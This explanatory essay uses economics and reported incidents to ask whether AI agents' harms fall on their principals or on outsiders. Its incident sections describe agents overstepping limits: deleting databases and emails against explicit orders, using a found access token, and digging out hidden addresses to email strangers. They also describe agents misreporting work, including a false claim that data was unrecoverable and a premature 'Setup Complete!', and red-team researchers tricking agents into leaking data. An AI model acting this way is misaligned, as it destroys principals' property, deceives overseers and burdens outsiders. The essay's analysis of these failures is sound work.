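# Who Bears the Harms of Aggressive AI Agents: Their Principals or Outsiders

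## What does it mean for an agent's harm to fall on its principal or on outsiders?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending messages, filling in forms, buying things, or writing and running code. People and companies increasingly give agents goals rather than step-by-step orders, which leaves the agent to choose the means, and some means do harm. The harm can fall on the person who deployed the agent, as when a shopping agent overpays, or on outsiders, as when a sales agent pesters fifty thousand strangers.

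Who bears the harm matters because the market tends to reject badly behaved agents when their customers suffer from the behavior, but may not when outsiders do. The common optimistic argument that such agents will lose out because nobody wants them therefore covers only the first case. Economists have worried about harm to outsiders for about a century, mostly in cases like factory smoke and straying cattle, and most of their vocabulary also applies to software.

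### Principals, providers and outsiders

When a small software company tells a sales agent to "book as many meetings as possible", the company is the *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. The *provider* is the company that builds the model or agent and supplies it to principals. Anyone else affected by the agent's conduct is an *outsider*. Some outsiders are *counterparties*, such as customers, suppliers or rival bidders, who are on the other side of a deal with the agent. Others have no dealings with the agent, such as visitors to a website that its requests slow down.

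Providers do not always draw the lines this way. Anthropic counts itself among Claude's principals in the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, alongside the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. Third parties are a separate group, whose interests Claude should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow. That grouping makes sense for training a model, but the provider needs its own category when working out who bears a harm, because it serves many principals with the same model and its interests can differ from theirs. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller, leaving the user $25 worse off and perhaps never aware of it.

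Riedl and Desai also observe that computer science has mostly modeled two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has always included a third party, the person the agent deals with.

### Two readings of an open-ended instruction

A competent, considerate employee told to "book as many meetings as possible" would take it as a request to work hard within unstated but commonly understood limits. They would contact people who might want the product, tell them the truth, and stop when they say no. Pursuing a goal that hard, and no harder, is *reasonable diligence*. On the maximizing reading, the number of meetings is the whole task, and any means of raising it is allowed unless someone has expressly ruled it out. *Aggressive conduct* is pursuit of the goal beyond reasonable diligence, by means that risk harm to the principal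 or to outsiders.

Agency law gives an agent implied authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document sent overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been having problems has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself. Anthropic similarly wants requests interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally".

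Agents sometimes carry on when a person would stop to ask. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes one that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, though YouTube dates only from 2005. The agent sorted the results by upload date and kept scrolling. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models may well do better. Nobody was harmed, but a sales agent with the same habit would send more emails.

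Riedl and Desai note that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. When the agent is software, someone else has to pay the $50 that the careless errand-runner would owe. The restraint that an employee's fear of penalties would provide must also come from elsewhere, either the agent's training or the incentives of the principal and the provider.

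Nor is aggressive conduct always disobedience. A sales director with a quarterly target might be delighted with the maximizing reading.

### The selection argument and its missing premise

The *selection argument* holds that markets will favor restrained agents because overreach costs the principals who choose them. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An agent overreaches, and the overreach causes losses.
2. The principal notices the losses.
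3. The principal blames the agent, rather than bad luck, the state of the market or its own instruction.
4. The principal switches to a more restrained agent, or restricts the one it has.
5. Providers follow the demand, and restrained agents spread.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it.

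Each step can fail in ordinary ways. A company may not track the losses its agent causes it, or may blame them on the sales team. More importantly, the list leaves out the premise that the losses must fall on the principal. If they fall on somebody else, the principal has nothing to notice. And if the overreach brings in more meetings, the same steps lead the principal to use the agent more, because it sees the extra meetings, credits the agent and buys more of it.

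The paperclip robot example shows how easy the premise is to miss. The store loses the stolen paperclips and other road users are put in danger, while the owner gets the paperclips quickly. The owner would probably still shut the robot down, but only because the police, the store or the owner's own conscience would make other people's losses the owner's problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this. They blame historical races to the bottom on safety, in industries such as mining and meatpacking, on companies' ability to push the costs onto others. They also contrast self-driving cars, where they think the market has rewarded safety, with social media, where it arguably has not.

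Economists have not settled which agents competition favors. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves the question open and raises the possibility that one type of agent will do better than another by exploiting it. The newest formal treatment, Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), separates harm to principals from harm to outsiders. In the model, firms give agents computing capacity, and the agents can divert some of it to a task that earns them a score the owners do not care about, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. This diversion reduces the firm's output. As agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each additional unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. Because the agents give some weight to profit, this pulls them back toward useful work.

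Diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output, and the discipline is weaker against this loss. Each investor in AI capacity allows for its own exposure but takes the probability as given, because one firm's agents hardly change it. In the one-sector version, under the conditions that Pinter sets out, the market installs too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. Pinter also builds a two-sector example in which the market installs too little in one sector. All this is theory, and the discipline in it comes from the agent's own weighing of profit, not from principals who switch products. It does not test the selection argument, but it does show that an owner can know about a shared risk, and even price it, without paying for its own contribution to it.

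### External harm, transfers and competition

Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which the investor collects, from the social net product, which also includes benefits and harms to other people. In one of its main examples, person A serves person B for pay and incidentally harms others, who cannot enforce compensation. Self-interested investors go by the private product, so resources go to the wrong places when the two products differ, and Pigou saw a case for intervention. The sales agent fits Pigou's example, with the provider as A and the principal as B.

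Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting B from A means harming A. He showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the amount of damage would not depend on who was liable. Suppose a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbor's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer means paying $3 in damages; if he isn't, it means giving up the $3 the farmer would have offered him to keep only two. But real bargains take effort to find, negotiate and police, which prevents many of them. Fifty thousand people who each lose ten seconds to an email, for example, will not pool their money to pay the sender to stop. In practice, therefore, the amount of damage does depend on who is liable.

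*External harm* is the net loss that an agent's conduct imposes on everyone except its principal. It can include *transfers*, where one party's loss is another's equal gain, and real losses, where nobody gains what was lost. Ordinary competition also produces losses, which need separate treatment.

Suppose a customer pays an incumbent vendor $900 a year for scheduling software that the customer values at $1,000. The sales agent wins the account for its principal, a rival vendor, at $800. Serving the customer costs either vendor $600. The table compares an honest win, in which the new product is just as good, with a dishonest one, in which the agent claims it is just as good but it is worth only $500 to the customer.

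| Change per year | Honest win | Win by false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | +$200 | +$200 |
| Customer | +$100 | −$400 |
| Incumbent vendor | −$300 | −$300 |
| Everyone together | $0 | −$500 |

When the agent wins the customer honestly, the incumbent loses $300, and the customer and the principal together gain $300. Economists do not call this a market failure, and a rule that made winners compensate losers would discourage better offers. Business that a rival loses to a better or cheaper offer therefore does not count as external harm, even though the two outsiders, the incumbent and the customer, are together $200 worse off.

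The false claim costs the same two outsiders $700. The principal gains $200 of that, which is a transfer. The other $500 is lost without benefiting anyone, because the customer ends up with worse software. The incumbent's $300 now counts as part of the harm because it lost the account to a lie rather than to a better product.

Distinguishing transfers from real losses helps predict how principals will behave. A principal gains from a transfer, so it has a reason to want more of it. A real loss is a by-product, so a principal that could easily avoid it would give up little by doing so, though it may have no reason to try.

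### The returned share

Harm that an agent does to outsiders can come back to its principal. The *returned share*, written λ (lambda), is the fraction of external harm that returns through the law, lost business or exclusion, as when a mail service blocks the company or a marketplace bans it. It ranges from 0, when none of the harm returns, to 1, when all of it does. A returned share of 1 would supply the premise missing from the selection argument.

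Suppose the agent sends 50,000 emails and each takes ten seconds of its recipient's time. That is about 139 hours, or about $4,200 at $30 an hour. Mail services react by sending the company's legitimate mail to spam folders for a week, and the company loses $420 in profit on missed orders. λ is then $420 divided by $4,200, or 0.1. λ measures what the principal loses, which can be quite different from what the victims recover. Here the recipients receive none of the $420.

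A one-in-ten chance of paying the full damage also gives an average λ of 0.1, but it affects the steps of the selection argument differently. A company can see a steady small cost in its monthly figures, but a rare lawsuit doesn't show up until it happens, so a company that has not yet faced one may conclude that its agent is performing well.

Some harm falls directly on the principal. If the emails produce forty meetings with people who were only being polite, the company's own salespeople lose the time. The selection argument applies fully to this kind of harm.

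Whether outsiders' losses come back to the principal depends heavily on whether anyone can trace them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) call the agent's version of this problem an "externality of action". An agent's order affects a vendor, a rival and workers who had no part in the delegation, and nobody can charge the cost to the responsible party until they work out who that is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a liability regime in which deployers bear the expected cost of the harms, which would push λ toward 1 by law.

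### The sales agent, act by act

Here is what the sales agent might do on the maximizing reading. The right-hand column lists possibilities, and none of them is automatic.

| What the agent does | Who loses what at first | What may come back to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Emails 50,000 strangers | Recipients lose time; mail services carry and filter the traffic; the company's own salespeople sit through useless meetings | Spam filters catch its legitimate mail; irritated prospects avoid it; a regulator may fine it |
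| Claims features that the product lacks | Customers lose time, and money if they buy; honest rivals lose sales | Cancellations, refunds, bad reviews or a lawsuit, if customers discover the falsehood and think it worth a fight |
| Scrapes a business directory around the clock for contacts | The directory pays for extra capacity; its other visitors wait | The directory blocks the agent or makes a legal claim, if it can tell whose agent it is |
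| Logs in to a partner firm's customer database with a password that nobody gave it | The partner loses control of its data and pays for an investigation; its customers lose privacy | The partner ends the relationship or sues; prosecutors may take an interest, if anyone detects the login |

Agents can make false claims even without a dishonest principal. In *Toolflation* (2026), an experiment with a market of real software tools, seller agents given a neutral instruction inflated their tools' descriptions and misled buyers they never interacted with.

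In the scraping and borrowed-login cases, the party that suffers is often badly placed to prevent the harm. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models agents that operate people's online accounts for them, and lists harms that the platform and third parties may bear: privacy leakage, fraud risk, system load and security vulnerabilities. In the model, investment by the agent's side reduces these harms, with diminishing returns. The directory in the example can block the agent and complain. The company and its provider could make the agent slow down, but they have little reason to unless they bear some of the harm to the directory.

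The company's liability for the login depends partly on how it worded its instruction. *How to Count AIs* (2026) sets out a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, and argues that the same analysis applies to people who use AI agents. Under this rule, the principal is liable to an injured third party when the agent acted with actual authority or the principal later ratified the act, provided that the act was a legal wrong or would have been one had the principal done it. A company that typed only "book as many meetings as possible" can argue that it never authorized anyone to use the password, but the partner firm can respond that the company told its agent to get results, set no limits and kept the meetings.

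## Which harms does the principal feel without being sued?

The selection argument is strongest when an agent damages something its own principal owns. A company whose agent deletes its customer database feels the loss without being sued. Some of the harm to outsiders also affects the company without a lawsuit, because customers leave, the press covers the harm or a platform bans the company.

### Why careless agents should lose out

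Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because of how organizations adopt technology. Before a company lets a system make important decisions, it tries the system on less important ones. An agent that takes orders too literally fails at that stage, so a company would drop the paperclip robot long before giving it more important work. Errors also limit the use of agents in routine work. Booking travel and answering customers are far less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still cost companies enough that they can't simply let agents learn on the job.

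Besides the agent's own good behavior, they count on companies to borrow controls from older fields of engineering, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and alerting a person when it strays. They are less hopeful about having a person approve every action, because either the person starts approving without looking or the arrangement gets "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They thus concede that competition can also weaken a safeguard.

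Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, with cautious deployment and voluntary disclosure, and it had the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers. In 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Cruise was about to close, Uber had already had to sell its unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whose effect on the company was still unclear. They think differences in safety caused much of this, and that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its license.

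Four companies make a small sample, and they probably differed in money and technology as well as caution. Their need for a license matters more to the selection argument. A self-driving car endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who aren't the company's customers and so can't punish it by going elsewhere. In Cruise's case, a regulator made the company bear the consequences of that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the regulation as light, but every company knew that it could lose its license. The example therefore supports a claim about markets in which somebody can shut a careless company out, which is narrower than the claim that customers will drive it out.

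Critics blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely on them more. Narayanan and Kapoor offer two reasons why the market did less to make social media safe than it did for cars. After a crash, it is fairly easy to tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what feeds do to people. The public has also had a century to form expectations about car safety. In the early decades of motoring, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

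In older races to the bottom, such as those among steamboat operators, garment factories and early airlines, customers and workers could rarely judge the danger. The races stopped once regulation made the companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a deployer might be so large that its bankruptcy would be little comfort, for example if its agent controlled nearly every consumer device and destroyed the data on all of them.

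### Three agents that deleted their principals' data

When an AI agent harms its own principal, market pressure should be enough to correct the problem without regulation. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026, all described by the people harmed, provide a rough test of this.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, and gives his account in its *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it wrote that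 it had run commands without authorization. It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he did. Within days the software blogger Jack Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

The second incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds of them. According to her explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. The software compressed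 the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction. Yue saw the deletions happening but couldn't stop them from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut the agent down.

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms, lost more. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found on a developer's machine. The token worked for the whole account. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted them all in nine seconds. Computing's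 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. At first, PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup.

In each case the principal found out quickly. Yue watched the loss happen, and Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a detailed account the next day. The selection argument requires principals to notice their losses, and they seem to do that well when the losses are this obvious.

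The principals were more reluctant to put all the blame on the agent. Yue called the episode her own "rookie mistake". Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. Lemkin was angry with the agent, but said the biggest issue was that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. A better setup would have prevented or limited the damage in each case. But a principal who blames the setup will fix it and keep the agent, and the selection argument needs at least some principals to switch agents.

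Yue's case also tests the idea that agents must prove themselves on small jobs first. Her agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she said had made her overconfident. The test couldn't reveal the fault because a small inbox never fills the context window. Testing on easy tasks screens out agents that are careless everywhere, but not those that fail only when the job gets long or complicated.

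### What the vendors changed and whether customers left

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025). Within 72 hours he had announced separate databases for testing and live use, a simpler way to restore lost data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. Replit's documentation page *Development and production* now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy.

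About a week after an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason for the change. The dashboard already had the 48-hour window, and Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that Railway had designed it to make destructive actions hard to take by accident. Software could bypass these protections through the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. PocketOS also got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

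In Yue's case, the agent made the first fix by adding a rule to its memory that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. OpenClaw is free software running on her own machine, so its makers would not have lost subscription revenue if she had stopped using it.

These repairs are good and closely match the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor expected the market to produce. But most of them limit what an overreaching agent can damage and do little to stop it from overreaching. Lemkin welcomed the separate databases but doubted that the planning mode would truly enforce a freeze, the order the agent had ignored. Whether an agent still overreaches matters little to a principal whose data is now safe, but it matters more to outsiders, because an undo window for a database can't take back an email that a stranger has already read.

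Lemkin kept using Replit. SaaStr (2026) recounts that by 2026 his company was running its marketing and customer service on two agents built with Replit, and that he interviewed Masad about them on stage. Together the agents cost about $257 a month in extra Replit fees, or roughly $3,100 a year, and Lemkin compares them with a mediocre marketing manager who would want $140,000. One frightening week and some lost work may be small compared with those savings, so staying can be rational.

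Replit didn't lose the wider market either. It was worth $3 billion in September 2025, two months after the deletion, and $9 billion six months after that, according to TechCrunch's *Replit snags $9B valuation 6 months after hitting $3B*. Masad attributes the growth to a shift from professional developers to people who can't program, who are probably also the customers least able to judge whether an agent's access is safe. The business outlet Founded reports that, by Replit's own count, people at 85% of Fortune 500 companies were building on the platform. This growth shows that a vendor can survive a spectacular failure if it fixes the immediate cause. It doesn't show how much pressure customers would have applied, or whether Replit would have grown more slowly, if the company had ignored the incident.

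Restraints on an agent also inconvenience the principal, and some customers resent them. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on a Replit user forum, one user accepts the reasons for separating the databases but finds it "honestly a little annoying" and asks for the old way back. Others suggest workarounds. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the PocketOS case, describes a similar temptation to bypass safeguards in Cursor. Cursor requires a person to approve every action the agent takes through an outside service such as Railway's, unless the user puts that service on a list of exceptions. People add services to the list because approving each step is tedious, and usually nothing goes wrong.

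### Leaked secrets and runaway bills

A principal will notice when an agent deletes data, but may not notice when it gives away a secret. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for many kinds of failure in six OpenClaw agents, each running on its own virtual machine with email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break the agents. The case studies show that certain failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them.

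Several of the failures hurt the owner:

- A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its own mail setup, after asking the researcher twice for confirmation. The owner had to reinstall it by hand.
- Another researcher invented an urgent deadline, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
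- An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a social security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail. When asked for the whole email instead, it forwarded everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details.
- One researcher sent two agents a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After ten of them, the owner's mail server stopped working.
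- Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them played on this until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people. Its owner ended the episode by telling it to stay.

In most of these cases the agents obeyed the wrong people, which isn't aggressive in the sense of pushing too hard toward the principal's goal. They did little on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. A provider could therefore fix overzealousness and still sell an agent that gives away its owner's mail. Owners have good reason to want both problems fixed, and the selection argument applies to both, but only if owners find out about them. An owner whose agent forwards a bank account number to a stranger may not learn of it until someone uses the number.

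The leaks also show how hard it is to find a harm that falls only on the principal. Other people had written many of the emails that Ash disclosed. The deletion at PocketOS also harmed the car rental firms, and Crane spent hours helping them reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Runaway bills are different because the invoice shows the amount. In the interview with Lemkin, Masad warned that an agent connected to a large company database can write queries that are very expensive to run. He said Replit had dealt with this by documenting its own data so that its agents could search more efficiently, which suggests that a company fixes what it pays for directly. By contrast, when Shapira and colleagues got two agents to keep answering each other's messages, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by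 which providers charge. At $25 per million tokens, that would be $1.50, so little that the waste could continue for months before anybody looked into it.

### How outsiders' losses come back without a lawsuit

Business relationships, like courts and insurers, can make a principal bear the harm done to others. Crane's hours of unpaid help are an example. Some of his customers had subscribed for five years and could not operate without his software, so their trouble threatened his income once they might leave. Repeat business has this effect when the victim notices the harm, knows who caused it, and has something the principal will want again.

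The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet. The sales agent's false claim from earlier gains the company $200 a year and costs the customer $400 and the incumbent vendor $300. Suppose the customer also buys payroll software from the company, which makes $1,000 a year in profit on that contract. If there is an even chance that the customer will discover the lie and cancel the contract, the company's expected loss is $500 a year, for a returned share of about 0.7. Since the lie gains only $200, a sensible manager would want the agent to tell the truth. If the customer buys nothing else, the company risks only the account it won by lying. The incumbent was never a customer, so it can't punish the company in either case.

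Publicity can affect companies even when they have no further business with the victim. Yue's post about her inbox drew close to 10 million views, and speakers debated it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology trade fair (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Masad began his public reply to Lemkin with "We saw Jason's post". Publicity also led AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, to change its policy on unsolicited email.

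Being well known helps a victim get an answer. Yue holds a senior post at Meta, and SaaStr has 1.27 million followers across its social media accounts. A dentist who lost the same number of records might have waited longer. The harm must also make a good story, as a deleted database does but ten wasted seconds do not. Readers also need to know whom to blame. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California who spoke at the same trade fair, uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming the algorithm. If the public accepts this excuse, a principal can benefit from its agent's conduct without taking the blame.

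Even enormous publicity may not be enough to bring change when the victims are outsiders. Ahmed recalls how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced images that "undressed" women and girls. Millions of people were disgusted, but in his account the threat of government action finally brought a change. Grok was answering users' requests, so this isn't a case of an agent overreaching. But it resembles the cases that worry critics of the selection argument, because the users got what they asked for and the women and girls in the pictures were not the customers.

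Exclusion is the third route. A marketplace can close a seller's account, a website can block an agent, and a regulator can withdraw a license, as happened to Cruise. Exclusion can hurt a principal far more than losing a few customers. A platform can also act on behalf of thousands of people whose individual losses are too small to pursue. But exclusion works only if the platform can detect the conduct and connect it to a principal who needs the platform and can't return under another name. A ban is serious for a company that sells everything through one marketplace, but a company that was only copying the site's listings may find another site to copy.

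The platform also has to get the facts right, and *Agents of Chaos* describes a case where this failed. After Ash wiped its mail setup, it posted about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password. In fact, a researcher had given Ash the password, which was fictional, and asked it to keep the secret. Nothing serious followed, and the post later disappeared. But a blacklist based on such accusations would punish the wrong principals, and businesses would soon have reason to ignore it.

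### When the principal's own losses teach it little

Even a principal that bears the whole loss may learn the wrong lesson from experience, especially when the loss is rare. Suppose an agent with broad access to a company's systems saves $1,000 a month compared with a more restricted one, but has a 1% chance each month of destroying data worth $150,000. The expected loss is $1,500 a month, so the company should choose the restricted agent. Yet about 89% of companies that choose the riskier agent will get through the first year without an accident, and about 55% will get through five years, having seen only the savings. A manager who insists on the restricted agent has to justify its higher cost without being able to point to a loss it prevented.

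Companies can learn from one another's accidents, which is the best reply to this worry and another reason why publicity matters. But this learning has limits. PocketOS lost its database nine months after Lemkin's posts made the same kind of accident famous. The Daily WTF argues that the dangers of Cursor were already well known, and that this makes the lack of strict supervision look even more foolish. But a company can know that an accident is possible without knowing how likely it is, and most people who hear such a story can name some precaution that they take and the victim didn't.

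Delay also makes it harder for the company to learn from the harm. SaaStr warns that companies often find AI-written code hard to understand when they later need to change or expand it. By then the app has been running for months, the person who chose the agent may have moved on, and nobody can say how much of the trouble comes from the agent and how much from the usual problems of growing software. The company bears all of the harm but may well buy from the same vendor again.

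Some losses stay hidden because the agent's own reports are wrong or missing. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the email in his mailbox at the mail provider. When Shapira and colleagues asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no instruction to stop, reported "Setup Complete!" and left them running on its owner's server. The agents that filled the mail server didn't warn their owner either. If a principal judges agents mainly by their reports, an agent that does damage and reports success can look better than one that stops to admit a problem.

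Lost business is often the least visible loss. The company with the sales agent can count its forty meetings but not the people who deleted the email, remembered the company's name and decided never to buy from it, because they have no reason to tell the company.

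## Who pays for unsolicited messages and floods of submissions?

The recipients bear the harm, but each of them loses very little. At $30 an hour, the ten seconds a reader spends on an unwanted email are worth about eight cents. Nearly everyone deletes the message because a one-minute complaint would take fifty cents' worth of time and mostly benefit the sender's other targets, while a lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover.

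The effort of writing used to protect readers from the more convincing kinds of unwanted mail. A salesperson who wanted to mention your latest project had to find out about it first, which limited how many people they could write to. An agent can do the research and the writing in seconds.

### How much harm a message does per dollar earned

The main attempt to measure this imbalance predates large language models. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Using the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated and monitored spam operations, they also estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million a year worldwide. Each dollar they earned therefore cost other people about $100. By comparison, driving imposes 10 to 30 cents of harm on others for each dollar of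 benefit to the driver, and car theft imposes $7 to $30 for each dollar the thief gains.

The cost estimate is rough, and other authors often cited $50 billion. If anything, the ratio of 100 is probably too low, because it compares American costs with spammers' worldwide revenue, and uses their revenue rather than their profit.

At that ratio, if even 1% of the harm had come back to the spammers, it would have used up all their revenue and they would have quit. They stayed in business, so the returned share, λ, must have been below 0.01 for spam.

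A comparable ratio for messages written by AI does not seem to exist yet, and the old one would be a poor guess. Companies that use sales agents mostly sell real products that some recipients want, which should make the ratio lower. But two other differences could raise it: filters have more trouble catching messages that all differ than one text sent a million times, and readers take longer to dismiss a message about their own work.

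In a hypothetical campaign, a company's agent sends 10,000 personalized emails at one cent each, for a total of $100. Recipients open half of them and spend ten seconds on each of those, which adds up to almost 14 hours, or about $417 at $30 an hour. Each sale is worth $200 to the company, and for simplicity the buyers neither gain nor lose.

| Sales | Company's net gain | Recipients' loss | Everyone together | Returned share at which the company would stop |
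|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $417 | −$317 | 0.24 |
| 2 | $300 | $417 | −$117 | 0.72 |
| 3 | $500 | $417 | +$83 | None |
| 5 | $900 | $417 | +$483 | None |

With five sales, the company nets $900, and the campaign does more good than harm. Its ratio of harm to gain is about 0.5, somewhat worse than driving's. With one sale, the company nets $100 and outsiders lose four times that, but the company still has a reason to send the emails.

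The problem gets worse as the agent works down the list to people who are less likely to buy. A company that counts only its own costs will keep going until it takes 20,000 emails to make a sale. If it also counted the recipients' time, it would stop at about 3,900. If the cost of an email fell to a tenth of a cent, the company's own limit would rise to 200,000 emails per sale, but the limit that includes recipients' time would rise only to about 4,700. Cheaper agents therefore widen the gap between how many emails are profitable to send and how many are worth sending once recipients' time is included. An agent told to "book as many meetings as possible" may not stop even at the company's limit unless somebody has given it a budget.

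### AI Village's acts of kindness

In December 2025, a group of agents with nothing to sell behaved much like the sales agent. They belonged to AI Village, where agents built on models from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer and a Google account. Sage, the nonprofit that runs it, gives the agents a goal and then mostly leaves them alone. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the goal for the week of December 22 was to do as many acts of kindness as possible and to make them as wonderful as possible. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. A Claude model wrote the page's day-by-day story, with a warning that it might contain mistakes, but the software developer Simon Willison independently traced one of the agents' emails through the experiment's logs.

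The ten agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 took open-source developers and Claude Haiku 4.5 took people in AI, and on the first day they sent 35 thank-you emails. For each email, they checked that the "Message sent" notice had appeared and then looked in the Sent folder. This confirmed that they had sent the email, but it was much harder to establish whether anyone had liked it. Few people answered, and the only warm response AI Digest mentions came from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents interpreted the silence optimistically and carried on, and by Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts.

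Opus had meanwhile worked out how to find email addresses that people had hidden. On GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, adding ".patch" to a code change's URL reveals the author's email address, even if their profile hides it. A considerate employee would take a hidden address as a sign that its owner did not want email from strangers.

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) shows from the logs that Opus used this trick to email Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The email to Pike was the third in half an hour on Christmas morning, after ones to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also design programming languages. Pike published it with a string of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Van Rossum replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known developer, told Opus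 to inform the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

The next day Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They obeyed at once, but started preparing code contributions to other people's projects instead, which would also have taken up strangers' time. About half an hour later Binksmith banned those too. The agents then wrote themselves a guide to being kind only with people's consent, and built a web form where people could ask for help.

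Measured in time, the harm was tiny. Even if there were 300 emails and each took a full minute to deal with, the recipients lost five hours in total, worth $150 at $30 an hour. Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted little time, but he changed the rule because people reacted much more angrily than he had expected. Pike was angry about what AI companies are doing to the planet and to society, and the thank-you note was the last straw. An estimate based on lost time doesn't account for that anger.

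The agents had done something similar before, with less effect. In an earlier two-week period, four Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained errors or made-up claims, but the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Binksmith later said his team should probably have changed the instructions then. The team changed them only after a handful of famous programmers complained.

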